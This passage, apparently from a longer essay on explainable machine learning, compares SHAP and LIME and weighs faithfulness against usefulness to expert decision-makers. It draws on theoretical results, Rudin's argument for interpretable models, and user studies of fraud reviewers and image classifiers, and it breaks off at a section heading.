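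Whether an explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who asks his friend Alice why she is so tanned. She replies that she was just in Rome. If Bob didn't know about the trip, he can work out that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he already knew, the reply may leave him as puzzled as before.

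Their formal model shows how Bob gets from the reply to the sunshine. Suppose he knows that Alice's tan came from a tanning salon, from being in Rome while it was sunny, or from both. Five combinations of the three facts (salon, Rome, sun) would then produce the tan. When Bob hears a message $m$, he updates his belief in each combination $w$:

$$P(w\mid m)\;\propto\;\text{Prior}(w)\cdot\mathbf{1}[m\text{ is true in }w]$$

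The last term is 1 if the message is true in that combination and 0 otherwise. "Because I was in Rome" is true only where being in Rome was an actual cause of the tan. That leaves two combinations, and it was sunny in both. Alice chooses what to say with this inference in mind, so the best reply depends on Bob's prior beliefs as well as on the facts.

### What SHAP and LIME leave out

SHAP takes a model, a case and a background distribution, and LIME takes a model, a case, a weighting for the perturbed copies and a limit on the number of features. Neither method has an input for what the reader wants to know, already knows or can do. A doctor, a hospital auditor and the patient therefore get the same numbers from the same settings, though they may want to know quite different things. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) distinguishes requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change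 and a general pattern, and notes that existing techniques answer different questions.

In the worked example, the model outputs 0.8 for the patient with findings A and B, and SHAP gives A a score of 0.4. Suppose the doctor treats patients whose risk is above 0.35 and suspects that the laboratory made a mistake about A. She wants to know whether repeating the test could change her decision. It could, because the model outputs 0.2 without A. But if she subtracts A's score from 0.8, she gets 0.4, which is still above her threshold, so she treats the patient without repeating the test.

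The SHAP score is correct, but it answers a different question from hers:

| Question about the model | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|
| How much of the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 belongs to each finding, averaged over both orders? | 0.4 to A, 0.3 to B |
| What would the output be without A? | 0.2, a fall of 0.6 |
| What would the output be without B? | 0.3, a fall of 0.5 |
| What would the output be without either? | 0.1, a fall of 0.7 |

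As with the planner and the carriage-builder, the falls of 0.6 and 0.5 cannot simply be added, because each comes from removing one finding while keeping the other fixed.

SHAP can represent a contrast through the choice of background distribution. Suppose the doctor asks why this patient scored 0.8 when another patient, who has only B, scored 0.2. If she uses the second patient as the background, SHAP gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0, which answers her question. But someone has to know the question in advance and choose the background to match. A background drawn from the whole population compares the patient with an average that the doctor may not care about. For a single what-if question, it is simpler to run the model again with A switched off.

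Páez would not count that as real understanding either. He argues that people who change inputs and watch the output are generalising from very little evidence, and that reasoning properly about what would happen requires knowing how the model works. He calls LIME's explanations functional because they relate inputs to outputs without regard to the computation in between. He doubts that anyone can use this kind of understanding to judge whether the model's patterns will hold for new patients. Four runs cover every possible case in the toy model, but with 30 features, a handful of runs reveals little about the next patient. Páez is asking here for more insight into the model, which supporters of faithfulness also want.

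The answers in the table are all about the model, but a doctor may have a question about the patient. If a laboratory error put A in the record, she needs the model's output without A. If the patient really has A and she is considering treating it, that output doesn't answer her question. For example, if A is a fever, a drug could lower both the fever and the model's output while the infection continued. If A causes B, curing A might also remove B, and the output would then fall to 0.1 instead of 0.2. Even that would be the model's estimate for people with neither finding, which may differ from the risk of someone who had both and was treated. In van Fraassen's terms, the two questions have different topics, the model's output and the patient's disease. Answering the second requires causal evidence, such as a clinical trial.

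### What researchers test

Machine-learning researchers have begun to make the same complaint about their own field. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in the ICML paper *Position*, argue that the field should put less effort into new explanation methods and more into working out what explanations are for. They call faithfulness "typically necessary" but "rarely sufficient". They make an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output, much like the users in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example.

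One of their examples of a faithful but useless explanation correctly reports that a different age would have changed the model's decision, but people cannot change their age. Another is a heatmap that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist has already found in a mammogram, but does not help her diagnose it or decide what to do next. They also criticise LIME for making users choose the neighbourhood size without specifying which aspect of the explanation that choice should control.

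Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, while 11 per cent claimed to include a user study.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, but the review asked 20 different questions, so each question got only about one check. Still, the gap between 56 and 11 per cent is probably too wide to come from coding errors alone. A bigger problem is that the review left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The figures are also not specific to SHAP and LIME, since only 18 per cent of the papers were mainly about feature attribution or the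 related heatmaps for images. And because the review recorded what papers claimed, some of the user studies it counted could be poorly done or include no experts.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. About 71 per cent had used feature attribution, and half had domain experts among their intended audience. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. To check that their explanations were correct, 44 per cent said they had compared them with expert knowledge, and 12 per cent had run a user study. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge tests whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

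Even so, about three quarters of the respondents said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and mostly academic, and people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that practitioners in earlier research were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Most of the respondents also produce or study explanations, and they may not know how much the explanations helped the doctors or analysts who received them.

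Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that theory will catch up with explanation methods as it is slowly doing in deep learning. Deep learning researchers found methods that worked long before they could say why, but they could see their predictions getting better. Explanation researchers have no comparable measure of progress. Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to measure it by whether explanations improve people's performance on a specified task.

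### Does fitting the reader mean pleasing the reader?

An explanation fitted to its readers may mislead them, because the easiest way to fit it is to tell them what they expect to hear. For example, a radiologist may readily accept an explanation that highlights a patch of lung when the model actually used the hospital's logo. Páez, who wants explanations to suit their users, warns that functional methods are especially easy to tailor to people's preferences and expectations, which makes them prone to oversimplification and bias.

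The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a more general version of this objection to van Fraassen. They argued that unless he restricts what can count as relevant, his theory lets anything count as an explanation. In his example of someone asking why an electrical conductor warped, even a witch's spell can be a relevant kind of answer, because the answer is judged only later. That judgment relies on background beliefs that the people in the conversation accept, so the spell might pass among people who believed in witches. Kitcher and Salmon reply that if van Fraassen rules such answers out, he has to admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which his philosophy denies.

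In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen holds that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can make it explanatory. Philosophers can argue about whether he is entitled to that restriction, but people who design explanations of software can adopt it because they can run the model. The doctor's situation determines whether she should hear about the output without A or the output without B, but it doesn't change those outputs, which are 0.2 and 0.3 respectively.

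Harding and colleagues build the same restriction into their account. They discuss a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because they made no difference, even if hearing about them might make the outcome less surprising to someone who knew little biology. In their model, "because" has to introduce an actual cause, but the speaker can choose which one to mention.

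This reply rebuts the charge that any explanation is acceptable, but choosing among true answers can still mislead. A lender can cite missed payments that did count against an applicant and omit another reason the applicant might have challenged. The answer chosen has to serve the reader's purpose, which may differ from the explainer's.

Nyrup and Robinson regard manipulative explanations as dependent on honest ones, as lies depend on people generally expecting the truth. This account doesn't help anyone detect manipulation. In their framework, whoever is discussing the system also sets the explanation's purpose, whatever the audience wants. A hospital manager might want explanations to get doctors to accept the software, while the doctors want to know when to overrule it. Nyrup and Robinson count it as a strength that their framework exposes such disagreements, but the framework does not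 settle them.

A doctor's decisions when the model is wrong should show whether an explanation helps her or only reassures her. An explanation that answers her question should help her catch some of the model's mistakes, while one that only reassures her makes her more likely to follow them.

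## The case against explaining complex models after the fact

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read directly, because explanations added afterwards are often wrong about the model and of little help to whoever has to decide. She disagrees with both the supporters of faithfulness and those who want explanations to answer the expert's question, since both accept the use of a complex model.

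She argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a readable model with the same outputs, so nobody would need the original. Any less faithful explanation is wrong for some people, one in ten if it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, and the user cannot tell which people those are.

An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can still mislead, because it can use different features from the model. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

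The dilemma applies more directly to LIME than to SHAP, because LIME's small model gets some outputs wrong, while SHAP scores can be exact without reproducing the model. But exact scores are still only a summary, and Rudin would prefer to call them "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

She also doubts that explained black boxes are useful. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot tell how far to adjust the score. It also takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype one input in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms will contain an error, and it is hard to spot how an error affects the result.

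Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, a rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

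This is a good argument against a secret formula, but a weaker one against complex machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be readable if its owner published it. She also claims more broadly that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones on tabular data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. This evidence comes from her own projects, and the claim needs checking for each new application.

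### When the methods disagree

A hospital that keeps its complex model may run LIME and SHAP on the same prediction and get two different lists of important features. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at US companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on one prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores could not be compared between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

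Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top few features in two lists: the share that appears in both, the share that also has the same position, the share that also has the same sign, and the share that appears in both with the same position and sign. The other two compare how the methods rank a set of features chosen by the user. Suppose LIME lists age, prior offences and sex, while SHAP lists prior offences, age and race. The lists share two of their three features, but neither is in the same position.

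The team applied six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to tabular data, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods looked more consistent when compared by how many of their top five features they shared, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. On news text, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95 per cent of their top image patches.

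Disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong. In another paper, Lakkaraju, who also worked on the disagreement study, and her co-authors show that eight methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. For the patient with findings A and B, for example, correct calculations gave A anything from 0.40 to 0.60. The model's complexity is also not the only cause of disagreement, since on some measures the methods disagreed as much about a logistic regression, which a person can read, as about a neural network.

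The practical problem is choosing between the lists. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The question was hard to answer well because the prompts did not say what decision the explanation should support. But data scientists at work often don't get a precise question either, and a clinician would probably find the choice even harder. A provider with an interest in the answer can also manipulate the explanation, and in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that legislators should not expect it to achieve its purpose in such cases.

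### How much a set of scores reveals

Suppose the hospital settles on SHAP and computes the scores exactly. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what the scores reveal about the model beyond its prediction. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but adds no information.

Günther and colleagues begin with all the models the user considers possible. Once the user sees the prediction for one patient, only the models that give this output remain. Once she also sees the explanation, only those that would produce the same explanation remain. They call the explanation informative if this final set is less complex than the set that remained after the prediction alone.

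To measure complexity, they use a standard quantity from learning theory, Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit pure noise. Draw $n$ patients at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best, and average the quality of that match over many draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

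Here $\sigma_i$ is the label of patient $x_i$, and "sup" stands for the best match that any function $f$ in the set $\mathcal F$ can achieve. A set containing one function has a complexity of zero because the coin tosses cancel out on average, while a set that can fit any labels has a high complexity.

The patient with findings A and B shows how this works. The doctor knows that the model outputs 0.8 for her and that all outputs lie between 0 and 1. She then sees SHAP scores of 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, with "neither finding" as the baseline:

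| Patient | Possible outputs, given the prediction | Possible outputs, given the SHAP scores too |
|---|---|---|
| Both findings | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| A alone | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| B alone | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 |

The scores fix the output for "neither", and the output for A alone must be 0.1 higher than for B alone. With a single random patient ($n=1$), the complexity is half the average width of the ranges across the rows. It falls from 0.375 to 0.225, so the explanation is informative. But if the doctor suspects that finding A is a laboratory error, she needs the output for B alone, which could still be anything from 0 to 0.9.

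With richer models, the scores may not reduce the complexity at all. Günther and colleagues prove this for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth. A patient's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the patient. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn patients will almost never have an exact value in common. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around each of those patients, give it the output that matches the coin toss, and still produce the required scores by adjusting its outputs elsewhere. Knowing the scores therefore does not limit the noise that the remaining trees can fit.

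A tree of depth $K$ cannot do this, because it has at most $2^K$ leaves. Fitting some sets of randomly labelled patients takes all of them, so the tree cannot also adjust its average output to fit the scores. The scores then rule out trees that the prediction alone would allow, so SHAP is informative as long as $n$ is large enough.

Unlimited tree depth is a problem even when features don't interact. In an additive model, which sums separate functions of one feature each, a SHAP score is exactly that feature's contribution relative to its average. Günther and colleagues prove that the scores are still uninformative if each function can be a tree of unlimited depth. Such a function may jump anywhere between ages 43 and 44, so a reader can't infer anything about age 44 from an exact score for age 43.

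### Which way will the output move?

Experts often want to know things like whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, or whether the model responds to the feature at all. One study of clinical trials took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite this study in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and show that the inference is unsafe in general.

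Their theorem covers SHAP but not LIME. It also covers any other method whose scores add up in the same way as SHAP's, provided that in an additive model each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

A feature's SHAP score does not show whether the model's output would rise or fall if that feature increased slightly. In a model whose only feature is age, the SHAP score for age is the output for the patient minus the average output. If the model outputs 0.6 for a 50-year-old and 0.5 on average, age gets a score of 0.1. The output could be rising or falling with age at 50, because the model's outputs at other ages can bring the average to 0.5 in either case.

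Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this freedom exists for any score and any pair of local behaviours if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. Suppose a doctor uses a rule to decide from the scores whether a model's output is rising or falling. If the rule guarantees a 70 per cent chance of recognising a rising output, it can guarantee at most a 30 per cent chance of recognising a falling one. She could get the same guarantees by ignoring the scores and guessing "rising" 70 per cent of the time.

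A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so a few contrived models could make it fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also measured average performance. In a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign for the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved individual features up and down by as much as 10 per cent of their range. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting both the direction of the change in output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

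These results count against a common way of reading SHAP scores more than against SHAP's definition, which compares a patient with a baseline and does not describe the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing small changes directly by changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary.

SHAP can also score an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, an objection associated with Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva. Suppose a drug makes a blood test meaningless. The model outputs 0.6 for every patient on the drug, whatever the test shows. For other patients, it outputs 0.8 after a positive test and 0 after a negative one. All four combinations are equally common. Consider a patient who takes the drug and tests positive:

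| Facts known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Drug | 0.6 |
| Test | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.6 |

Learning about the drug raises the average by 0.1 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.1 if it comes second, so the drug's score is 0. The test raises the average by 0.2 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.1. But a negative test would not have changed this patient's output, and recording her as not on the drug would have raised it to 0.8. SHAP still credits the test because the test matters for other patients.

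The features in this example are independent and the calculation is exact, so better estimation would not help. Amoukou and Brunel find in *Regional Explanations* (2025) that even under those conditions, neither Shapley values nor LIME can reliably detect locally important features. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues objected in 2020 that attempts to repair Shapley values as a measure of importance add new complications, such as a need for causal reasoning.

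### From the theorems to a real hospital

Whether an explanation is informative depends on which models the user considers possible, so none of the theorems proves that SHAP is useless for a particular model. A developer who has limited her tree to a depth of six can use that knowledge when she reads the scores, but a doctor who isn't told about the limit may be unable to rule out any models from the same scores.

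The doctor probably assumes that a patient's predicted risk does not fluctuate sharply between the ages of 43 and 44. If the model is that smooth, her assumption may make the scores informative, but the scores are not evidence that the model is smooth. Günther and colleagues therefore find it hard to imagine using current post-hoc explanations for audits or high-risk decisions unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable.

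Their definition also classes an explanation only as informative or not. SHAP counts as informative even for trees of depth 20, which can have more than a million leaves, though its scores might rule out very little. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much information an explanation contains. A hospital therefore cannot use their theorem to decide how complex a model can be before its scores stop being worth showing. The doctor could read all eight leaves of a tree of depth three and would hardly need the scores.

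A developer can make up for some of the missing knowledge by guaranteeing that similar patients have similar SHAP scores. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that this guarantee makes the scores informative if the permitted variation is small enough. SHAP scores add up to the prediction, so if they vary little among similar patients, the prediction does too.

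Stable scores can still mislead a doctor about the effect of a single feature. In a heart-disease example from the 2026 paper, among patients similar to the one whose prediction was being explained, older patients had higher SHAP scores for age. Yet raising this patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowered her predicted risk, because the scores of other features changed as well. A doctor reading the scores would naturally conclude the opposite, that the model would give her a higher risk if she were older. That reading is safe only if the model is at least approximately additive near the patient.

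### Imperfect methods and unavailable alternatives

Christoph Molnar, who wrote a book on SHAP, thinks such critics ask for too much. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he accepts many of their objections as guidance for research. But he argues that a scenario in which a method misleads someone is not enough reason to abandon it, and that people should use imperfect methods that do more good than harm. He points out that SHAP gives the expected answer for a linear model and recovers the curves of an additive one. In his experience, different interpretation methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model.

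That experience conflicts with what most of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees reported, but the two are not directly comparable because Molnar was partly thinking of methods that describe a model's overall behaviour, while the interviewees were comparing explanations of single predictions. His examples also don't counter Günther and colleagues' result on additive models. Plotting SHAP scores for many patients can reveal a whole curve, but a doctor who sees one patient's scores gets only one point on it.

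Molnar admits that nobody can feasibly measure whether explanation methods do more good than harm across all their uses, but his standard is easier to apply to a single use. A developer looking for bugs can check a strange score by running the model again, so a wrong score may waste only a few minutes. A judge setting bail can't check a score that way, and Rudin's argument is about decisions like bail.

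Rudin's alternative, using readable models instead, may not be available, however. She concedes that they can take a lot of computing and expert effort to build, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. A hospital that buys its software cannot rebuild it. In image recognition, deep learning has a large advantage in accuracy. Rudin says researchers can build in some forms of interpretability there without losing accuracy, but that interpretability is much harder to define.

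People can also fail to understand a formula they can read. A doctor will learn little from a five-term scoring rule if one of the terms is a ratio that an engineer invented to improve accuracy. Rudin's claim about accuracy is limited to data with meaningful features, which somebody has to construct first. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others that found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

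When experts do understand the features, they can find information in a readable model that a list of scores doesn't give them. The doctor who doubts finding A could look up the output for B alone, and the doctor whose patient takes the drug could see that the blood test does not count.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She recognises that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Vendors would then have to try building an interpretable model, and a hospital could see how much accuracy it would give up for a model its doctors can read.

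## Whether more faithful explanations are more useful

A hospital or bank that keeps its complex model has to choose an explanation method, and the simplest way is to run a faithfulness test and use the method that scores best. That makes sense only if a better score leads to better decisions. People who put faithfulness first tend to expect that it does, at least roughly, while those who think an explanation must answer the expert's question expect little benefit from a more accurate answer to a different question. The fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues examined this issue with people using SHAP.

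### Eight versions of SHAP

The team compared eight versions of SHAP, including the marginal and conditional versions, that differ only in what they substitute for an absent feature. Joint-marginal SHAP separately draws a value for each absent feature from the population, so it also ignores correlations among the absent features. The zero baseline uses zero, the mean baseline uses an average, and the uniform version draws any value in a fixed range with equal probability. Counterfactual SHAP uses values from altered copies of the case that would get a different prediction, and filtered conditional SHAP uses values from cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range.

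The 37 participants reviewed cases about maternal health, consumer credit, home loans, income and card fraud. Each participant saw several versions in random order without knowing which was which, and some cases came with no explanation. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts. On four of the five datasets, at most one in seven reviewers said they knew the subject, though many knew machine learning and Shapley values well. Domain experts usually know their subject well but know little about these methods.

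Some participants were better reviewers than others and some cases were harder, so raw averages could mislead. The team therefore used mixed-effects regression, which accounts for differences between people when each person contributes many reviews. They also adjusted for the dataset, the participant's experience, and how uncertain and how wrong the model was on each case.

The results of these models are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4. An odds ratio of 1.19 would raise those odds to 4.76, a probability of about 83 per cent, and an odds ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. In the table, accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation. Clarity is relative to the average explained review, because reviews without an explanation have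 no clarity rating.

| Version of SHAP | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Accuracy (odds ratio) | Clarity (odds ratio) | Confidence (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
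| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy or clearly saved time, and the zero baseline made a typical review about 16 per cent longer. The versions differed much more in how clear participants found them and how confident participants felt. If participants had called an average explanation clear half the time, they would have called the zero baseline clear 36 per cent of the time and joint-marginal SHAP 60 per cent. If half of the reviews without an explanation had received the top confidence rating, conditional SHAP would have raised that share to 61 per cent. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which is a little strong, since the estimates for uniform and marginal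 SHAP can't be distinguished from no effect.

The accuracy result is also less conclusive than it looks. For conditional SHAP, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time without help could therefore be right anywhere from 73 to 85 per cent of the time with it. The study divided 3,735 reviews among nine conditions, or about 415 each if the split was even. Reliably detecting a rise from 80 to 85 per cent takes about 900 independent reviews per condition, so the study could easily have missed a gain of that size, which a bank would care about.

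### Confidence and overreliance

Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign of overreliance, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call it a severe risk. But their study didn't measure overreliance directly. An explanation may only make an analyst surer of a decision she would have made anyway. To measure overreliance, researchers have to compare how often people accept the model's wrong predictions with and without an explanation.

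Participants in the study did much worse when the model was wrong. Each unit of error in the model's score multiplied their odds of a correct decision by 0.19. They may have followed the model's incorrect scores, but cases that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. The figure also covers reviews both with and without explanations.

The two versions that raised participants' confidence most were also the ones the software computed least accurately. To produce scores in milliseconds, the team trained neural networks to imitate a slower KernelSHAP calculation. For the zero baseline, the network and the slower calculation agreed on the most important feature 90 per cent of the time. They agreed only 63 per cent of the time for conditional SHAP and 53 per cent for counterfactual SHAP, so the charts for these two versions often put the wrong feature first, even by each version's own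 standard.

Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The result does not favor the explanations that such software displays, so there is no obvious commercial motive for it. The fraud transactions are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun that part of the study, but the team published the review records.

### Faithfulness scores and people's ratings

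The zero baseline had the best deletion score of the eight versions and the worst clarity rating. Filtered conditional SHAP had the best insertion score and the second-worst clarity rating. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared the metrics with the ratings case by case, with the same adjustments as before, and found no positive association between any standard metric and clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

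They conclude that faithfulness metrics are good for debugging but cannot replace tests with people. That seems right, but the case-by-case analysis was about clarity and confidence, which are perceptions, so it doesn't show whether the more faithful explanations were more useful. No version detectably changed accuracy, so there was little difference in usefulness for a faithfulness score to predict.

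*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that automated metrics agreed only weakly with people's ratings of explanation quality, and that combining more metrics often made predictions of those ratings worse. Even a metric that closely matched the ratings might measure only plausibility.

### Predicting what an image model will do

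An earlier study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested whether explanations help people learn how a model behaves. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening out careless participants, analysed responses from about 240 in each of three scenarios. Each person studied five images with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. Some people also saw heatmaps during the study phase, made by one of six feature attribution methods, none of them LIME or SHAP. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, so the heatmaps could help only if people had learned something about the model from them.

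The heatmaps helped most with a model that told wolves from huskies by the background. By the last round, people who had studied the best heatmaps predicted the model's output correctly 84 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for people who had studied none. The gains were smaller with a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, and no method helped with a model that often confused red foxes and kit foxes.

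Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. The researchers warn that focusing on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful.

Their control group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking parts of the image and had nothing to do with the model. In the wolf and leaf scenarios, this group predicted the model's behaviour less well than people who saw heatmaps from any of the six real methods. In the wolf scenario, it also did slightly worse than people who saw no heatmap. The real heatmaps therefore helped because they contained information about the model, not merely because they gave people a colourful picture to study.

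The same method could also work well for one task and poorly for another. Simple saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, tied for last in the wolf scenario and for first in the leaf scenario. Colin and colleagues suggest that these speckled maps suit fine details like leaf veins better than a patch of snow. They suspect that heatmaps in general were the problem in the fox scenario. A heatmap can mark a fox's ears without showing whether the model responds to their width or shape. Across the three scenarios, heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions looked alike in both classes. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes from this work that such methods are enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

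A SHAP chart names the feature, and the fraud reviewers could also see its value, so the difficulty with the foxes may not arise with tabular data. The chart still doesn't show how the features combine.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, also found that people and automated tests ranked explanation methods differently. They showed 62 people only the pixels of a face that a method scored highest and asked whether the face was happy or angry. People consistently answered most accurately with one method, but no method was clearly best when the model received the same pixels. However, people could do this task without understanding the model, so a method that always revealed the mouth would do well even if the model relied on the forehead.

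### Why a correlation can go missing

These results fit the view that faithfulness matters less than researchers have assumed, but they also fit several other explanations.

The metric may test the wrong kind of faithfulness. For the doctor who doubts finding A, LIME's score with a very narrow kernel leads to the right decision and SHAP's leads to the wrong one. Yet SHAP would score as more faithful on a test that removes both findings at once. A researcher who used that test in a study of doctors with this question would find that the less faithful explanation was more useful, although it helped only because it was accurate about what the doctors needed to know.

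Such mismatches are likely. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and others, who applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for image heatmaps and found that the metrics measured different notions of faithfulness. Removal tests can also favour a method that uses the same replacement values as the test, a criticism that Colin and colleagues mention. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) proposes checking a metric on a readable model whose correct explanation is known, so that any error measured in that explanation must come from the metric.

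Noise can hide a real relation as well. When a researcher correlates two imperfect measurements, the result shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, the share of variation in each that is not noise. If the true correlation between faithfulness and usefulness is 0.6 and each measurement has a reliability of 0.5, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.3. Colin and colleagues' study has 12 data points from the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, six methods in each. With 12 independent points, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.33 to 0.75, so a study of this size could easily find a correlation of zero or slightly below.

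A link between faithfulness and usefulness is also hard to detect if the methods hardly differ in faithfulness. The average deletion scores of the eight SHAP versions range only from 0.11 to 0.20, and most varied by about 0.1 between samples of cases. The fraud reviewers also saw only the four features with the highest scores in each case. Errors lower in the ranking would worsen an explanation's results in some faithfulness tests, but the reviewers could not have noticed them.

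Explanation methods differ in more than faithfulness. Some heatmaps are speckled and others smooth, and some charts put nearly all the weight on one feature. If the more faithful methods are also harder to read, that difficulty can cancel out any benefit from their faithfulness. To rule this out, a researcher has to vary faithfulness while keeping everything else the same.

### Changing faithfulness on purpose

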